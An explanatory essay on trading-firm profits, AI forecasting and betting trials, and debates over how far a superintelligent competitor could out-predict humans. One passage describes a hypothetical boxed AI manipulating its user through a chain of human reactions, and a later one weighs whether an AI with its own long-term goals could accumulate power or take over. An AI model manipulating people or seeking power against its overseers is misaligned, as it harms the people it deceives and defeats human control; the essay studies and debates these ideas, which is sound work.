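Based on a chart in Virtu's filing, its daily trading income averaged about $1.5 million, with a standard deviation of about $0.5 million. Zero was thus about three standard deviations below the average. If daily income followed a bell curve, one would expect about two losing days in 1,278, so the average and standard deviation are enough to explain Virtu's famous record.

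The square-root law alone would predict even steadier profits. If the trades had been independent and equal in size, a 50.4% win rate would have put the average day about 14 standard deviations above zero. It would take only about 140,000 such trades a day to put the average three standard deviations above zero. This estimate is rough because real trades differ in size, but it suggests how much diversification even a market maker loses when many of its trades succeed or fail together.

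Virtu made money almost every day, but its profit per trade was small, at a little over 50 cents in early 2014. In 2013, with 151 employees, it had a net income of $182 million. Fortune (2015) reported at the time of the share sale that critics took the near-perfect record as a sign that fast traders have unfair advantages. Virtu attributed the record to diversification, technology, low costs and strict risk limits. It told investors that it avoided predictive trading, so a firm can evidently profit almost every day without forecasting prices better than anyone else.

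### What speed is worth

One of the advantages critics had in mind, speed, can be measured. When the price of a share-index future jumps in Chicago, related securities elsewhere are briefly on offer at out-of-date prices. Fast firms race to trade at those prices before the firms that posted them can cancel. They all see the same news and know how to respond, so the fastest firm wins.

Ordinary market data record only the winners of races to trade. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for the 350 largest British companies for part of 2015, including the orders and cancellations that arrived too late. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

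A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the biggest British companies, had 537 races between trading firms a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, and one in five winners lost money within a second. Luck also played a part. In about 4% of races, small random delays in the exchange's computers led it to process the winner's message first, although the runner-up's had arrived earlier.

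At £2 each, the races in all 100 shares come to roughly £27 million a year. Extrapolating their results to share markets worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues estimate a total of about $5 billion a year. Six firms won 82% of the races they studied. A newcomer that won every race worldwide would earn about $5 billion a year from shares, however intelligent it was, because the total depends on how often prices go out of date and by how much. Exchanges could eliminate most of this profit by collecting orders for a moment and matching them all at once instead of one at a time.

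### Jane Street's record year and its worst month

Other kinds of trading bring in far more money. Jane Street, a New York firm that makes markets and also trades and invests with its own money, took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025 with only 3,500 employees. That was a Wall Street record and 11% more than JPMorgan, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Its rival Citadel Securities took in about $12.2 billion that year, Sen (2026) reported for Reuters. It then took in a record $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *城堡证券前九个月净交易收入达创纪录的150亿美元* (2026).

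Jane Street's revenue in that one year was about 40% of Medallion's reported profits over three decades. Revenue is counted before pay and other costs, so it is larger than profit, but the comparison shows that trading firms can earn more from financial markets than Medallion's capacity allowed. A firm has much more room to grow if it trades many kinds of securities in many countries and earns money by serving customers as well as by forecasting.

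Part of the revenue came from a few large investments. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that stakes in private companies and funds, mainly the AI developer Anthropic, added about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025. Bets like these are too few for luck to average out under the square-root law, and nobody can tell from the outcome whether Jane Street was skilful or lucky.

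Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, trace part of the loss to bets on Asian shares and part to an investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies. eFinancialCareers, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Jane Street had put $2.5 billion into the fund and that the stake had grown to $10 billion before it lost up to $7 billion. At the time, a partner wrote to colleagues that the firm's short-term trading seemed more profitable than ever.

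Jane Street's decade without a losing month therefore didn't show how risky the positions that failed in July were. A firm can build a very steady record from thousands of small trades, then lose more in a month on a few large bets that depend on the same industry than most of its competitors earn in a year. Jane Street could afford the loss. Even after the loss, it had earned more than $40 billion in trading revenue in 2026 by mid-August.

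### Survivors, secrets and access

All of these firms are famous because they succeeded. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two economists who would win the Nobel prize in 1997, also earned exceptional returns for several years, using a lot of borrowed money. It lost most of its capital within months in 1998. Lists of brilliant trading firms now leave it out, though it would have been near the top of any list made in 1997.

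Selection of this kind cannot explain Medallion's returns, which are too large even for the luckiest of 10,000 funds. But it does make the firm a poor guide to what very able people should expect, because many mathematicians and physicists have gone into trading and nobody has a complete count of those who failed. Fama and French estimated that true ability among mutual funds had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. An edge of around 60% is far too large to come from the same bell curve, so something besides a somewhat cleverer manager must account for it.

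Secrecy makes it hard to say what explains these firms' success. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Secrets Spill Into Open and Face Rivals’ Scrutiny* (2025) reports that Jane Street does not publicly identify a leader. Firms have good reason to hide a profitable method, since competitors who copied it would use up the limited profits it can make. But outsiders then can't tell how much of a firm's profit comes from clever forecasting and how much from cheap credit, better data, faster connections or questionable conduct. In 2025 India's securities regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating the market. The firm called the charges erroneous in an internal memo, according to Business Today's *Caught in SEBI’s net, Jane Street calls manipulation charges “erroneous”* (2025).

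Medallion's returns stayed far ahead of the market, according to Fortune, even though computing power became much cheaper over the fund's three decades and competitors tried hard to build similar systems. This is the best evidence that Medallion had more than equipment, since competitors could buy the equipment too. Renaissance's lead may have come from better ideas, or from years of cleaned data and tested signals that a newcomer would have to rebuild. The published record is consistent with either explanation.

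## Trials of AI models in forecasting, betting and trading

Trading firms keep their methods secret, but researchers who test general AI models in forecasting, betting and trading usually publish the rules and results, including losses. They often give competing models the same information and starting money, so better data or cheaper credit can't explain which model wins. But most trials are short, and developers often replace a model before it has a long record.

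### Scoring a forecast

Researchers judge both AI forecasts and betting odds by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

If 70% is the best estimate that anyone could make, even a perfect forecaster will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. More generally, when an event has a true probability p, a forecast f has an average score of

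p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term comes from irreducible noise and the second from the forecaster's error. Someone who says 80% when the true chance is 70% scores 0.22 on average. The second term is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a low score can still hide overconfidence, which matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to size bets.

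Noise also makes good forecasters hard to tell apart. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 80%. The second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.05 when it rains and worse by 0.15 when it stays dry. On average it is worse by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.092 per question, so it takes about 340 independent questions like this for the average gap to equal two standard errors.

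The score alone doesn't show how close a forecaster is to the limit. A perfect forecaster would average 0.25 on coin tosses but 0.08 on events that each have a 91% chance of happening. Scores are therefore comparable only on the same questions. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, score 0.096 in a list of published results in *Foresight Arena* (2026) but 0.081 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

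### Forecasts against human experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasts about events that have not happened yet. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's "dataset" questions come automatically from databases of economic statistics, share prices and the like, while its "market" questions come from prediction markets and similar sites. In 2025 the best model in the institute's sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

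By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best, Cassi AI's, uses several models to search for news, split up questions and combine forecasts. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a result at least as unfavourable to it would occur 41% of the time. The figure for Google DeepMind's system was 14%, which neither proves that it was worse nor provides good evidence that it was equal.

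Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that in April 2026 humans still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a rescaled Brier score where higher is better. Cassi's system had passed the superforecasters on those questions by July. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a more durable criticism, that the superforecasters have not made predictions for the benchmark since 2024. The institute estimates how they would have done on newer questions, but acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

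The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions during the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, and hid the humans' forecasts from the bots. The bots' score is zero if the two teams do equally well and negative if the humans do better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the newest result.

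| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could be six points better than the other. But the improvement since 2025 is too large to be luck. Easier questions may explain part of it, though ForecastBench shows a similar trend with different questions.

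In spring the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions but finished with nearly the same score, because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. Individual professionals did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten had a higher total than any single bot in spring, and four did in summer.

Combining forecasts from a few bots helped, but adding many more did not. In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while the combined forecasts of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Combining forecasts works when the forecasters are good and make different mistakes, so adding many weak or similar bots helps little.

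De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the separate Metaculus Cup in August 2026, while the contest was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such agents. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but considers it an open problem how well this success carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions. An example of a conditional question is how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

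### Matching experts without beating the price

A forecaster can match the best humans and still have no edge as a bettor, because the market price may be just as good. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price with each market question, so they could copy it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many did better than the price. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and of those with enough completed market questions, 442 scored worse than the price. None beat it after a correction for the number of tests, which allows for the few who would look better by luck alone.

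Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Their near-tie shows that both the system and the superforecasters forecast well, but not that either could make money.

The mathematics of Kelly betting makes this exact. If q is the probability implied by fair odds, p the bettor's estimate and p* the truth, wealth grows by

D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p)

per bet in natural logarithms, where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how wrong a set of probabilities is. The bettor gains only if p is closer to the truth than q. If the true chance is 55%, the odds imply 50% and the bettor believes 60%, the two terms almost cancel and the bettor gains nothing, despite having picked the right side.

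### A season of soccer bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI models this task. Each model started with the equivalent of £100,000 and bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one match day at a time. It could write its own prediction software using three decades of results and detailed player statistics, and it received new data after each match day. Each model went through the season five times.

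The odds came from real bookmakers and included a margin of about 5.3%. On a bet priced as an even chance, a bettor therefore had to win about 52.7% of the time to break even. The models had to place at least one bet every match day, but the bet could be for a penny.

| Bettor | Average number of bets | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 115 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
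| Claude Opus 4.6 | 202 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | 221 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 178 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |
| Human betting analyst | 39 | +5.1% | one run | one run |
| Human AI researcher | 140 | −4.3% | one run | one run |
| Standard statistical model | 249 | −15.4% | one run | one run |

Only three of the 25 AI runs made a profit. Judging by the range of results, the two best models' average losses have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so they could be bad luck. Repeating the season gives less information than playing five different seasons, because the match results are the same each time. The human analyst's profit could also be luck, since by the analyst's own model, a strategy like this would lose money over its 39 bets 38% of the time.

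Forecast accuracy is stronger evidence than profit here. Grady and colleagues compared the models with the market by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Even the two best models were worse than the market by 0.016. By the Kelly growth formula, a bettor who placed full Kelly stakes on such forecasts would lose about 1.6% of wealth per bet, even if the bookmaker took no margin.

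Much of the loss came from mistakes that better players could avoid. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function to calculate Kelly stakes, never used it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for handling newly promoted teams, although one of them, Luton, had not played at that level since 1992.

Experts from betting funds helped write a checklist of good practice, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 26.5% and the human analyst 73.1%. When Grady and colleagues gave Opus the checklist, its score rose to 55.0% and its average return over three runs improved to −0.7%. Three runs are too few to prove that the advice worked, but the improvement suggests that the models hadn't reached the limit of what the data allowed. Newer models have since replaced all five tested.

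### Bots in prediction markets

On the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each traded with $10,000 of real money on Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. Each model could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8% and averaging 22.6%.

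Costs may explain much of this. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. A trader who buys at that price must be right 51.75% of the time to break even. Fees alone would take about 21% of an account that traded its whole value seven times at that price.

On Polymarket, the same models lost an average of only 1.1%. They started there on 9 February and could choose from the whole exchange instead of a fixed list. One of them won 71.4% of its settled bets, but a high win rate is weak evidence of edge, because someone who buys only 90-cent contracts should win 90% of the time and still make nothing. Zhang and colleagues also report that a newer model gained 6.02% in three days of simulated trading on Polymarket, far too short a period to be informative.

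The models behind the six losing accounts traded the same Kalshi markets at the same time and could easily have lost on the same events, so their results are weaker evidence than six independent losses would be. Their returns also depend on both forecasting and trading skill. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) separates the two by replaying past market decisions with the forecasts held fixed, so only the rules for turning a forecast into a trade can change the result.

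### Live trading contests

The best-known trading contest, Alpha Arena, gave six models the same instructions and $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. It lasted just over two weeks, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, and ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four had between $4,126 and $5,799. The average loss across the six models was about 30%.

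The final balances had a standard deviation of about 34% of the starting money. If an account typically rises or falls by 9% a day, as one trading cryptocurrencies with borrowed money easily can, luck alone would produce a spread that large in 15 days. For a trader's average return to be two standard errors above zero after 15 days, the trader would need an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 10, compared with about 2 over a full year.

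The contest therefore can't show that Qwen was the best trader. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* credits Qwen's success to its restraint in trading, but one winning account isn't enough to tell whether restraint or luck was responsible. The organiser told Benzinga that language models handle series of numbers poorly, and that the models in the contest had received no other information. The contest did not test whether a model that could read the news would do better.

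*When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test on shares and cryptocurrencies, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that AI agents can trade profitably in real time. But the results varied widely. One trading program lost 38.7% on Tesla shares when it ran on GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% when it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. No model was consistently the best across assets, which one would expect if luck explained most of the differences.

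Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), whose laboratory built two trading systems for customers, report a much larger record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. In the newer system, customers created more than 500 agents to trade cryptocurrency derivatives between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over one four-day period, the agents made a profit on 41% of their 353 completed trades, compared with 50% of 16,009 trades by a sample of human customers of the same exchange. The standard error of the agents' figure is about 2.6 percentage points if their trades were independent, which they probably weren't.

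Fees account for only part of the losses. At a common fee of 0.055% per trade, the agents lost $217,000 in the first seven weeks, and without fees they would have lost $148,000. The simulation left out some costs of real trading, so the agents would probably have done worse in real markets. Barton and colleagues found no sign that the agents could predict the direction of prices.

The agents also handled risk badly. They typically took positions worth five times the money they put up, whether the market was calm or volatile. A Kelly bettor with a fixed edge would have staked less when prices moved more. The median trade lost 0.11% in the calmest sixth of cases and 0.98% in the most volatile sixth.

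Barton and colleagues then gave several leading models 416 situations from the live system and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. Either the available information was of so little use over such short periods that a more intelligent model couldn't profit from it, or 416 cases are too few to detect a small difference between the models.

### Remembering the answers

Tests on past events are quicker and cheaper than live ones, but can suffer from look-ahead bias, in which a forecaster benefits from information that nobody had at the time. A language model, for example, may have read about the outcome during training. In the soccer test, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, then noted that it had to rely on its statistical model instead.

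General knowledge of a period can also help a model forecast its results. The 2023–24 season had 3.28 goals per match, well above the historical average of 2.67. A model that had learned this in training could forecast higher scores without having memorised any particular match, and an auditor would find that hard to detect. Web searches are another risk, because a page that looks old may contain later information.

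*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its AI system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on past ForecastBench questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, but 1.65% of the system's search results contained leaked information. Leaks that gave away the answers to only one question in 37 could lower a score from 0.111 to 0.108. The system's test on future events covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish it from the market consensus.

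This objection does not apply to ForecastBench, the Metaculus tournaments, Prediction Arena, Alpha Arena or the trades that Barton and colleagues recorded live, because the outcomes were unknown when the forecasts and trades were made. Nor does it undermine the losses in the soccer test, since remembering results could only have helped the models, though a profit in that test would have been much harder to interpret.

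### Many traders with the same model

A trader's edge may disappear when many others use the same model. This can happen quickly in the betting pool for Hong Kong horse races. In the earlier example, with a $1 million pool and a horse whose true chance of winning was 15%, one well-informed bettor could make at most about $1,420 on average, by staking $12,700.

Now suppose that ten bettors have the same forecast, and that it is as accurate as before. If each allows for the others' bets and chooses the best stake, they bet about $24,600 in total and make about $430, or $43 each. If each ignores the others and stakes $12,700, their combined bets worsen the odds so much that each loses about $4,900 on average.

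Similar crowding occurred with real money in the older of Barton and colleagues' two systems. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 accounts, all using the same Qwen model with different settings and instructions, traded 12 speculative cryptocurrency tokens. On 1 March, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within an hour. The accounts' holdings also grew more alike. Of the tokens held by either account in a pair, the share held by both rose from an average of about 30% at the start to 47% by the end.

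Only 16.2% of accounts finished with a profit, and the median account ended with about half of its starting value. Trading costs added to the losses from crowding. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and selling with the whole account 15 times would have halved it even if prices had stayed still. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show what would have happened with a variety of models.

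Shared models also weaken the protection that comes from making many bets. If 1,000 accounts have an average correlation of 0.2 because they react alike to the same news, they spread risk only about as well as five independent accounts. A company that runs all of them can't rely on gains in some to offset losses in others. When the accounts all sell at once, each sale lowers the price for the rest. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes.

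## Arguments about how much a far more intelligent competitor could win

The models in these trials forecast about as well as skilled people or worse, so their results are weak evidence of how a competitor far more intelligent than any human would do. Some writers on AI think randomness would keep such a competitor from doing much better than the best humans at forecasting, strategy and persuasion. Others think it could do much better, or that it could get what it wanted without predicting events much better than people do.

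### Chaos and the reach of a forecast

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, makes the most general case for a limit on what intelligence can achieve. It considers a mind with unlimited thinking power that still obeys the laws of physics. Humans may already be close to the best possible performance at a task because it is easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because nobody could ever do it well. Heninger and Johnson think even such a mind could not reliably forecast a chaotic system far ahead, because small errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, for example, historical averages for a place predict its weather better than simulations do.

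The length of a forecast grows much more slowly than the precision of the measurements behind it. *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger 2023) uses the example of a pinball, whose position becomes about five times as uncertain with each bounce. Suppose a forecast fails once the uncertainty reaches 2.4 centimetres. A player who knows the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can then predict about two bounces. Knowing it to a thousandth of a millimetre extends the forecast to six bounces, and knowing it to the width of an atom, which is ten million times as precise as a millimetre, extends it to 12.

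Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can see, but how much this limits winnings depends on the contest, because a competitor can sometimes profit repeatedly from short forecasts. A player who can predict six bounces has a large advantage over one who can predict two, and has it again with every new ball. The profitable forecasts in share trading are also short. The machine-learning models that predicted the next trade lost their advantage within five minutes, yet trading firms make large profits over such periods.

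Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks still leave much room to outperform humans. They also point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when single events are not, and a casino needs only the averages. But the statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably over time, which makes the averages unreliable too. Qian and Hua found a similar problem in share trading, where a method that forecast well in one quarter could fail in the next.

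Chaos counts against stories in which an AI plans a long chain of human reactions in advance. Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes an AI, confined to a box, that says something to its user. The remark slightly changes the user's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that no human could have foreseen. The AI would have to predict the reactions of many people in turn, and each reaction can magnify the error in its forecast. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in this way, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how much chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain. An AI that could observe the result of each step and adjust its plan would have a much easier task.

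### Irreducible error in forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to far surpass people, as it has in chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they think, the randomness of events makes a lot of error unavoidable, and "human performance is essentially near that limit". As examples, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The humans in this comparison can work in teams and use simple software.

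The forecasting results so far are compatible with this prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute says its July 2026 results are more consistent with AI having matched superforecasters than with AI having passed them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, lists the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those already falsified or soon to be, but it is too early to say that the forecasting prediction has been falsified.

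But a tie is weak evidence for a ceiling, since any forecaster that goes from worse than humans to far better must match them at some point. Even a long plateau near the human level would be ambiguous, because a system that mostly copied prices set by humans would stop improving there, however predictable the events were. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw.

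The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to expect the limit to be at the human level. People looking for the limit in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits, in 2010 the best individual superforecasters, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters without software. Better forecasters or better methods surpassed each. It adds that evolution did not select humans for assigning accurate probabilities, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the maximum possible accuracy.

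Poker supports this reply, since Libratus showed that even the best specialists had been playing well short of the limit in a very noisy game. The AI Futures Project concedes, however, that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have less room left for improvement than most fields. Broken records show that earlier guesses at the limit were too low, but not how far away the limit is now.

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that it is unclear how much their prediction should allow for minor human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. If AI beats human teams only by avoiding such mistakes, the two sides could disagree about whether its advantage is meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the essay in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, and plan to publish a book on the same framework in 2027.

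### Long plans and the other limits on intelligence

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that greater ability improves strategy only over a limited horizon, because the error in a forecast grows as it reaches further ahead, until a simple rule of thumb does just as well. Extra ability therefore helps most with questions of middling difficulty, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the "Goldilocks zone". They conclude that an AI engineer, whose designs others can test immediately, would have a much larger advantage over humans than an AI chief executive, whose strategy takes years to test.

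Barak and Edelman cite the army entrance tests of Swedish men. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.7 for members of parliament. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees, which would be expected if ability helps. The data also include nobody far outside the human range, so they cannot show what such a mind would add.

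A more serious difficulty is that short-term successes can add up to long-term power. Barak and Edelman classify choosing shares to hold for a week as a short-term task. Medallion's owners apparently became rich over 30 years by making short-lived bets, without having to forecast the economy 30 years ahead.

Barak and Edelman answer that people can use short-term AI systems too. They imagine an AI with its own long-term goals competing against humans who have powerful AI tools. For example, a firm run by an AI might compete with one run by a human, with both employing AI engineers. If the tools are equally good, the AI's only advantage is in strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect ability to matter least. The argument holds only if the human adds something, or at least doesn't get in the way. In a footnote, they recall that teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs alone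 in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament of that kind seems to have taken place since the much stronger program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer added anything.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, expects AI to transform science but also sees limits. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) treats intelligence as one input among several, just as an air force needs planes as well as pilots. The other inputs can run short. Experiments on living cells take time, and particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories. He also points to laws and habits that slow things down, and to physical laws that make some things impossible. He thinks even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can today.

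Amodei's point about data agrees with Barron and Cover's bound on the value of information. A new instrument can raise that bound, but more reasoning cannot. Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many limits over time, for instance by inventing experiments that need no live animals or speeding up construction of a larger particle accelerator.

Amodei also uses a test of skill much like the one researchers use for poker players and fund managers. A small number of scientists, often the same people repeatedly, made the discoveries that drive biology, which suggests to him that skill mattered more than random search. Early success also brings money and good colleagues, so repeated discoveries may partly reflect those advantages. Amodei guesses that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026)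 repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI.

### Small edges add up

An AI that was no more accurate than a good human could still win much more in total, because it could place many more bets. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a start-up founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander suggests that a person may need hours to find and study one mispriced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds every week.

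The account multiplied about 57,000-fold, which is nearly 16 doublings. A Kelly bettor who won 55% of even-money bets would typically need about 2,200 bets to do this, or ten a day. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because in a series of fair bets the chance of ever multiplying a starting sum by 57,000 is at most one in 57,000, however the bettor varies the stakes. Even if 1,000 people had each tried it with $35, the chance that any of them would succeed by luck is below 2%.

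Alexander asked the founder whether the AI could do it again, which would have brought in hundreds of billions. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten went further, predicting that opportunities will vanish immediately once everyone in the market uses a superhuman forecaster. The argument from repetition is therefore strong as long as new mistakes keep appearing, and the supply of those mistakes determines the total winnings.

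### Some noise may be ignorance

Another reply to the low-ceiling view is that much apparent randomness only reflects what humans don't know. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Impacts essay, one commenter objects that a system nobody can predict today may be partly predictable to something with better measurements and more computing power. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the crucial question is whether humans have already found nearly all the regularity in the world. It says there seems to be no principled reason to assume they have, so the burden of proof falls on the low-ceiling view. It adds that if chaos made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either.

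Timing the ball made roulette more predictable, but no player can predict the order of a shuffled deck without cheating. Elections and wars lie somewhere in between, and nobody can directly measure how predictable they could become.

Indirect estimates are possible. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, also by Alexander, starts with the case for a low ceiling on forecasting skill. In 2010 Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for football games and 6% for film takings, which Reeves takes as a sign that the simple models may already be near the limit. Alexander objects that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games unpredictable. On the sports questions, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than that of always guessing 50%. Metaculus's professional forecasters, who answer mostly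 geopolitical questions, beat that baseline by 0.13.

Geopolitics is therefore more predictable than American football. But those 0.13 points measure only what the professionals have predicted so far, which could be close to the limit of what is predictable or far from it.

Alexander then makes three guesses about the best possible AI, based on the size of past advances. For each, he considers a market at 50% and estimates the average probability the AI would give to an event that goes on to happen. His averages imply the forecasts and gains in the table if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that events it rates 64% likely happen 64% of the time.

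| The best possible AI's lead over top human forecasters | Average probability it gives to what happens | Forecasts that produce this average | Average gain per dollar staked, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as prediction markets' lead over simple models | 54% | 64% or 36% | 28 cents |
| As large as the lead of Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, over ordinary professionals | 56% | 67% or 33% | 35 cents |
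| As large, in relative terms, as computers' lead in chess | 62% | 74% or 26% | 49 cents |

The first guess, 54%, is barely better than a coin toss but could still be very profitable. Suppose the market prices every event at 50 cents, and the AI correctly gives half of them a 64% chance and the other half a 36% chance. Of the events that happen, about 64% will be ones it rated at 64% and the rest ones it rated at 36%, for an average forecast of 54%. Each forecast differs from the market price by 14 points, so buying the underpriced side for 50 cents gains 14 cents on average, or 28 cents per dollar. The bettor who wins 52% of even-money bets gains only four cents per dollar.

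A ceiling that looks low when measured by accuracy can still allow a very large edge. The numbers are rough. They depend on future advances resembling past ones, and Alexander describes his conversions between scoring scales as napkin math. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will far surpass the best humans.

### Choosing the contest and the stake

Someone who can't predict most things may still do well by acting only on the predictable ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* remarks that only a fool gets into avoidable situations that demand a genius. Another commenter, on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, suggests asking an AI for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

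Average accuracy can hide this kind of advantage. Suppose a forecaster agrees with the market price on 95 questions out of 100. On the other five, the price is 50 cents and the forecaster correctly sees a 60% chance. Benchmarks require an answer to every question, and over all 100 the forecaster's Brier score is better than the market's by only 0.0005, a difference far too small to detect. But investors can wait for questions where they have an edge, and betting only on those five would make 20 cents per dollar staked on average, before fees.

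A competitor can also stake more when the edge is larger. Suppose half of a bettor's even-money bets have a 52% chance of winning and the other half have a 60% chance. If the bettor can't tell which are which, they should treat each as a 56% bet, and their wealth will grow by about 0.72% per bet. A bettor who can tell stakes 4% of their wealth on the weaker bets and 20% on the stronger ones. They win just as often, but their wealth grows by about 1.05% per bet, which is about 45% faster.

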